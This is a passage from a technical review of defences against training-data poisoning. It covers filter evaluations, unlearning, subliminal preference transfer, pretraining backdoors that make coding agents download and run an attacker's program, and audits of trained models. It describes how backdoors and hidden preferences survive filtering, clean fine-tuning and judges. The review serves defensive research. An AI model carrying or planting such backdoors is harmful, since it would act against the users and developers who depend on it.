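A trigger that never appears in clean data would be an extreme case, because no clean samples would outweigh the poison. This suggests that the number of poisoned samples should matter most for backdoors, and their share of the data should matter most for general damage. But Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoor success, and their link between the regression model and real language models is partly a hypothesis.

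### Whether the filter deserves the credit

An attack may weaken after filtering even if the filter is bad at finding poison. Deleting any data removes some poison by chance, and results can vary between training runs. A fair test therefore compares the model trained on filtered data with one trained after deleting the same number of samples at random. Both should use the same seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights.

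In the speech study, deleting 30% of the recordings at random left the attack success rate at 99.5%. Li and colleagues ran a more thorough comparison for TraceGuard, their filter for image-text data, with three matched seeds. The table shows attack success rates, with standard deviations across seeds. One of the comparison filters used ordinary measures of similarity and density.

| Samples deleted | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
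| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.4% ± 12.5 | 67.2% ± 3.5 | 88.7% ± 3.2 |
| Random, same number as TraceGuard | 28.4% ± 22.4 | 57.5% ± 2.6 | 88.8% ± 1.8 |
| By similarity and density, same number | 26.8% ± 10.3 | 62.0% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.0 |
| TraceGuard's choice | 1.6% ± 0.3 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 4.2% ± 1.9 |
| All the poison and nothing else | 1.3% ± 0.1 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 5.6% ± 1.1 |

TraceGuard did almost as well as deleting exactly the poisoned samples, so its choice of samples mattered. Random deletion still reduced BadCLIP's success by about 10 percentage points, so without this comparison, a filter no better than chance could have looked mildly effective. Results for the Text-Guided Backdoor varied widely between runs, so a single run could have been misleading.

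TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP but still failed to stop it. In a separate test with one seed, the poison TraceGuard missed was enough to sustain the attack. Deleting only the poison it had found left the attack's success rate at 79%, compared with 81% when nothing was deleted and 1.6% when all the poison was deleted.

When TraceGuard deleted its usual clean samples as well as poisoned ones, the attack's success rate was 92%. Deleting random clean samples and no poison gave 94%. Both rates are higher than the 81% measured without a defense in the same test. Clean samples may have been counteracting the attack, in which case over-cleaning helped the attacker. The evidence is weak, though, because the undefended rate was 93% in the main test, which suggests that differences of this size can occur between runs.

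### What deleting clean data costs

Over-cleaning can do more damage to accuracy than the attack does. In the speech study, the spectral signatures filter deleted 43% of the clean recordings and 70% of the poison. The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and accuracy fell from 87% to 71%. Triggered recordings made up only a twelfth of the test set for these figures, so the attack could account for a loss of at most about 8 points.

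Thebaud and colleagues' own filter was gentler. On a dataset without poison, it deleted 5.5% of the recordings, and accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. When the filter deleted recordings only from the class that looked most suspicious, it removed 1.4% of them overall, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. But when the attacker poisoned recordings of the word "no", a smaller class, the restricted filter picked the wrong class and left all the poison, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

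Average accuracy can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose an SVM trains on 95 negatives at −1.8, five negatives at −5.8, 97 positives at +2 and three positives at −0.5. None of the points are poisoned, and the three positives at −0.5 represent a rare but genuine group. With $C=1$, the boundary is at −1.15 and every point is on the correct side.

A sphere filter that deletes the most distant 5% of each class removes all three unusual positives, and the boundary moves to +0.1. The model now misclassifies every new member of the rare group at −0.5, but its overall error is only 1.5% if new data have the same distribution.

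Rare samples are hard to replace because a model may get an unusual input right only if that input, or one very like it, was in the training data. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that calls such a sample memorised. A typical sample is safer to delete because the model can learn the same pattern from other samples.

The subpopulation attacks on trimming showed that an attacker can exploit this. A stricter filter would not stop such attacks, because the clean samples in the attacked group look more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

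The regression theory gives another reason to avoid a strict filter when there is little poison, because the best cutoff rises as $\epsilon$ falls. With $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=1$, it should be about three times as high for 0.01% poison as for 1%. A defender who always deletes the most extreme 5% does not adjust for this, but adjusting is difficult because the defender rarely knows $\epsilon$.

Cleaning can lower accuracy even when it deletes no clean data. Against Shadowcast, another attack on models that handle images and text, Li and colleagues deleted all the poison and kept every clean sample, as a perfect filter would. Attack success fell from 97% to 0.2%, but performance on clean inputs also fell, from 90% to 70%, apparently because the poisoned samples had helped the model learn its normal task.

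### When the poison turns up after training

A defender who finds poison in a finished model's training data can delete the poison and retrain from scratch, but this can be very expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning is meant to get a similar result by adjusting the existing model.

In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), the fastest methods corrected the effect of flipped labels in about 10 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes. Pawelczyk and colleagues later tested eight unlearning methods on harder attacks. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned samples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

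The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisoned images. SCRUB trains the model to match its earlier outputs on the remaining data and to diverge from them on the poisoned images.

| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 69.6% |
| More training on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| More training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
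| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 43.3% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poison | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

More training on the remaining data recovered most of the lost accuracy here but usually failed against targeted attacks such as gradient matching. Reversing the training steps helped against gradient matching on the image network, but not against a backdoor in the language model GPT-2. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim would struggle to choose a method.

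Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison moves a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary samples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that further training on clean samples barely affects. In the earlier backdoor with the score $x_1+8x_2$, for example, clean inputs have $x_2=0$, so lowering the weight of 8 would not reduce the loss on them. The researchers found support for both explanations in linear models trained on a network's features, but it is unclear how well the explanations apply to whole networks.

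Souly and colleagues' results suggest that samples aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour can work better. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German. Because they knew which behaviour to correct, they could then fine-tune the model on 100 German questions with English answers, which cut the attack success rate to below 30%.

Retraining removes only the poison that the defender has found. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the new model can learn the same trigger from the poison that remains. Schoepf and colleagues explain that a few remaining poisoned samples with a shared trigger can restore a backdoor that works on any input, while a few random labelling mistakes mostly affect the mislabelled samples themselves.

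The REM method tries to remove the effect of undiscovered poison as well as known poison. It first adds spare neurons to the network and trains the original part to stop fitting the known poisons. It then trains on the whole dataset while steering the known poisons through the spare neurons, so that those neurons learn the unwanted pattern. Finally, it deletes the spare neurons. If the undiscovered poisons share the pattern, this should remove much of their effect too.

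The researchers tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, of which the defender had found 10% to 100%. The corruption was random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, or a backdoor. The table averages over all these cases.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 53.6% | 90.5% |
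| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM clearly beat retraining when some of the poison was still hidden. This doesn't overturn Pawelczyk and colleagues' conclusion, because the tests did not include gradient matching or language models. Finding most of the poison still matters for other methods. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse quickly once the defender has identified less than 80% of the corrupted samples. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings, even when all of the poison had been identified.

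Sometimes the defender no longer has the training data at all. For this case, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose collecting a small set of new samples with the same kind of corruption and briefly training the model on them, which makes the problem worse. The change in the parameters then shows roughly which direction to reverse. If $\theta$ is the original set of parameters and $\theta_{\text{worse}}$ the set after this extra training, the corrected model is

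$$\theta_{\text{corrected}}=\theta-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{worse}}-\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The defender doesn't need any of the original poisons, but does need to know what kind of corruption to imitate.

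## Language models: what filtering training text does and does not stop

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, so it has no single boundary between two classes. Poison can still give it a switch. For a prompt $x$, compare the probability of the attacker's output with that of an ordinary reply:

$$s(x)=\ln\frac{P(\text{attacker's output}\mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary reply}\mid x)}$$

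In a backdoor attack, the poison raises $s$ only for prompts that contain the trigger. Poison that gives the model a preference raises $s$ for every question on some subject. The goal of cleaning is to return $s$ to the value it would have had with unpoisoned training text.

The switch between the two kinds of reply is usually gradual, because most systems pick each token at random according to its probability. If these are the only kinds possible and $s=-3$, the attacker's output appears in about one of every 21 replies. Nobody can compute the full set of prompts that trigger the attacker's output, so researchers estimate it by sampling replies.

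### Poison with visible content

Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that simple checks can find poison that contains something odd. One check compares word counts in the suspect data with those in a reference dataset and flags samples with overused words. In another, a second language model reads 1,000 samples, lists suspicious themes and removes every sample that matches one.

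The judge and the word counts both found every poisoned sample in a dataset whose trigger was a made-up word. Stronger versions, which the researchers tuned to the attack, also found every sample in a dataset that makes a model adopt Hitler's persona. On a dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge found all the poisoned samples, but the word counts found none. In a test with answers hidden in innocent-looking wording, a judge that had the code removed all 1,035 coded samples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

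Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, combined content checks with influence estimates to repair models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed a document's tone, added toxic language, changed a fact or skewed the portrayal of a social group. The defence works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including the poison.
2. Estimate how much each sample affects the loss on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the 20% with the most influence.
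3. Flag any of these whose summary is toxic, biased, or at odds with its document in tone or facts.
4. Reverse the training on the flagged samples for at most 50 small steps, stopping early if summary quality drops too far.

When 10% of the training data was poisoned, unlearning removed the effect of 85.3% of the poisoned samples from summaries of new documents, averaged across nine models and six datasets, with almost no loss of summary quality. Retraining without the detected poison removed the effect of all of them and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning. Unlearning saves more time on larger models, where retraining takes hours.

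Thota and Nilizadeh also tried adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker spread the poison evenly over high, medium and low levels of influence. In another, the attacker mixed all four aims.

| Attack | Precision | Filter recall | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Spread over influence levels | 84.6% | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Mixed aims | 87.3% | 85.9% | 90.8% |

Spreading the poison lowered recall by almost 17 points but barely changed recovery. The missed poisons may have done little harm, or reversing the training on the detected poisons may also have undone the effect of similar ones that were missed.

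The exact figures are uncertain, since the paper's introduction gives a recovery rate of only 78–82% under adaptive attack. The recall figures also seem to leave out poison that the influence ranking missed. For one model, the top 20% of the ranking contained 86% of the tone-reversing poison, yet the reported recall was 93%. If the 93% counts only the poison in that top 20%, the true recall was about 80%. The content checks also matched the four attacks, so the defender knew what kinds of damage to look for.

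### Poison without visible content

The main experiments in *Phantom Transfer* used poisoned data that looks like ordinary short answers to everyday questions. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on it to plant a preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then asked each model 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on comparable clean data did so 0.25% of the time.

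The table shows averages over all 16 combinations of model and target, using poisoned data that came from one particular model.

| Defence | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51% |
| Delete 10% of samples at random | 56% |
| Word counts, ordinary reference data | 52% |
| Word counts, clean version of the same data as reference | 53% |
| Judge that doesn't know about the attack | 53% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 48% |
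| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 36% |

Random deletion cannot have strengthened the attack much, so differences of about 5 points are probably due to chance. Only paraphrasing had a clear effect, but even then the attack was far stronger than with clean data. The word counts and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poison, and the versions not tuned to the attack flagged about the same share of the clean data.

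Five more defences were tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini, bringing the total to eleven, including random deletion. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and a general outlier detector left attack success rates of 30% to 82%. The fifth, a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, reduced the Stalin attack's success rate to 0%, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

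These tests were harder on filters than most real situations would be, because every sample in the main datasets was poisoned. Spectral signatures and similar methods look for an unusual minority, and these datasets had no clean majority to compare it with. A defender's best option with such a dataset is to reject all of it. Draganov and colleagues also ran the filters on features from a separate text model, whereas Tran and colleagues had found that spectral signatures needed features from the poisoned network. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these filters would handle a small amount of such poison.

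The attack also depended on the fraction of samples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so adding enough trustworthy clean data would weaken the attack. But a backdoor version worked even though half of its 50,000 samples were clean. The models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan or, to a lesser extent, the United States. The fully informed judge and the paraphrasing didn't stop this version either.

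The attacks' strength was hard to predict. In tests on three further models, the Reagan attack succeeded 6% of the time on Gemma 4, 74% on Llama 3.1 and 96% on Qwen3. The Catholicism attack succeeded 38%, 40% and 12% of the time on those models, respectively.

A model can also pass on its preferences when it paraphrases text without changing the meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained models on paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal. This raised the new models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though the paraphrases had passed strict filters for faithfulness.

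Draganov and colleagues don't know which features of the text carry the preference. Each sample may have a tiny effect in the same direction. Mehra and colleagues' image attack similarly shifted a whole class slightly while every image still looked normal.

Examining the dataset as a whole may reveal more than examining samples one at a time. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for a readable prompt that would explain a whole dataset. In standard tests with hidden traits, SALVE reliably found prompts that named the trait. It sometimes did so even when training on the data did not pass the trait on.

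### Clean training after poisoned training

Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of web text, then train it further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. One might expect clean data in the later training to remove a backdoor planted during pre-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pre-trained each one on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used clean data to train it as an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands, in three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent write a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

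One trigger was a type of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in text the agent reads. The table shows results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs.

| After this stage | File path: any of 32 replies | File path: each reply | Rare string: any of 32 replies | Rare string: each reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
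| Pre-training | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 replies contained the command. A single reply contained it about half the time. Hu and colleagues argue that the higher figure is appropriate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

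The two measures also show that the behaviour varies between prompts. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of producing the command, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is 44% for the rare string, where $p=1.8\%$. The actual share was 10.5%, so a minority of prompts accounted for most of the successes.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective because the model had not yet learned the conversation format when pre-training ended. A developer who tested for the backdoor before fine-tuning would have underestimated it. Ordinary tests would have missed it at every stage, since the poisoned models performed as well as clean ones and almost never wrote the command without the trigger.

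Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, the final figure was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The middle model's results ranged from 24% to 84% across training runs.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned something like a fact from the poison, and that the later clean data never contradicted it. The result extends earlier work on chatbots in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, where three of four attacks with 0.1% poison had measurable effects after clean fine-tuning and preference training.

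Hu and colleagues tested no filters, so their results don't show that filtering the pre-training text would fail. They added the poison to a ready-made web dataset, so it never went through that dataset's quality checks. They argue that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, partly because 250 documents can be enough for a simpler backdoor. The poison also read like ordinary technical writing, so it had few features a filter could detect. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that pre-training poison can work even when the target behaviour never appears in the text.

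An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that partial filtering could still help. With the rare-string trigger, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the text reduced the rate at which at least one of 32 replies succeeded from 20.0% to 0.8%. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents would make the same cut, if the ones it missed were as effective as the average one. But each figure comes from a single run, and the rate was 1.4% at an even lower 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The researchers did not test smaller amounts with the more effective file-path trigger.

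### Clean data mixed with the poison

Adding clean data to the same training stage as the poisoned data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 samples intended to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. These samples alone had no effect. With 100,000 similar clean samples added, none containing the name, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and none that didn't. Training on the poisoned samples alone for just as long still had no effect.

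The same happened in a small image classifier. Adding 9,000 clean images raised the attack's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, simplified here with made-up penalties. Let $a$ be the weight on the task and $b$ the weight on the trigger. Every poisoned sample contains both the task and the trigger, and fitting it requires $a+b=1$. Suppose regularisation penalises the trigger's weight more heavily, so that training minimises $a^2+9b^2$. Then $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, so the trigger has little effect on prompts unrelated to the task.

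Now add $N$ clean samples that contain the task but not the trigger and require a score of zero. They add $Na^2$ to the loss, which gives

$$b=\frac{N+1}{N+10}$$

With 90 clean samples, $b$ rises to 0.91. The clean samples rule out the task as the explanation, so the model relies on the trigger instead.

If the model instead trains on the same clean samples after the poisoned stage, it no longer has to fit the poison, so $a$ falls towards zero while $b$ stays at 0.1. Only deleting all the poison and retraining brings $b$ to zero.

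The effect requires a trigger, which may be why clean data weakened the main Phantom Transfer attack, which had none. In a set of 30,000 samples, the German backdoor failed when all the data were poisoned but succeeded 58.7% of the time when 30% were. A filter that removes only part of the poison from a heavily poisoned source could therefore leave a more dangerous mixture, especially once the developer combines it with clean data. Testing a suspect dataset on its own would not reveal this risk.

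### Checking sources and auditing the model

Filters can miss poison that leaves no visible sign in the text, so Draganov et al. and Hu et al. both recommend recording where training data came from. A developer could then favour trusted sources, or drop an entire source after finding a problem in part of it. This approach would suit a dataset that is entirely poisoned but has no sample that looks suspicious on its own. Neither group tested it, and a developer could not tell from these records that someone had taken over a trusted source, as can happen when a web domain expires.

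Auditing the trained model is a further check, with mixed results so far. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models about their favourite things and loyalties, a judge found something wrong in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan models and in 30% of those of a clean model, but the judge often failed to identify Reagan as the target. An automated auditor called Petri barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked much less well on the backdoored models, where the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

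More specialised audits did better. Thota and Nilizadeh made small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measured how much more often a model's summaries then left those sentences out. Clean models had an average score of 3.0 and poisoned ones between 8.2 and 10.9, so a threshold of 7.5 separated them perfectly. Under the adaptive attacks, the lowest average was 8.1, only 0.6 above the threshold. The test applies only to summarisation and needs clean models for comparison.

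In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden traits in a model's parameters without knowing what the traits were. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes copies of one model on several datasets that all come from the same suspect model. A hidden trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time, while the changes due to each task should differ between datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average parameter change and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets.

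Strengthening this direction made the models mention the trait in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the trait with almost no loss of ability. The tests covered only animal preferences passed between copies of the same model, whereas Phantom Transfer also works between different models. STIFLE always returns some direction, so a person has to decide whether it represents a trait.

For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, for instance by requiring human approval for risky ones. They did not test this, but it could stop the harmful action whatever the trigger was, though the backdoor would remain in the model. Checking commands would be less useful against a planted preference, which can influence many harmless-looking answers without producing a command to block.
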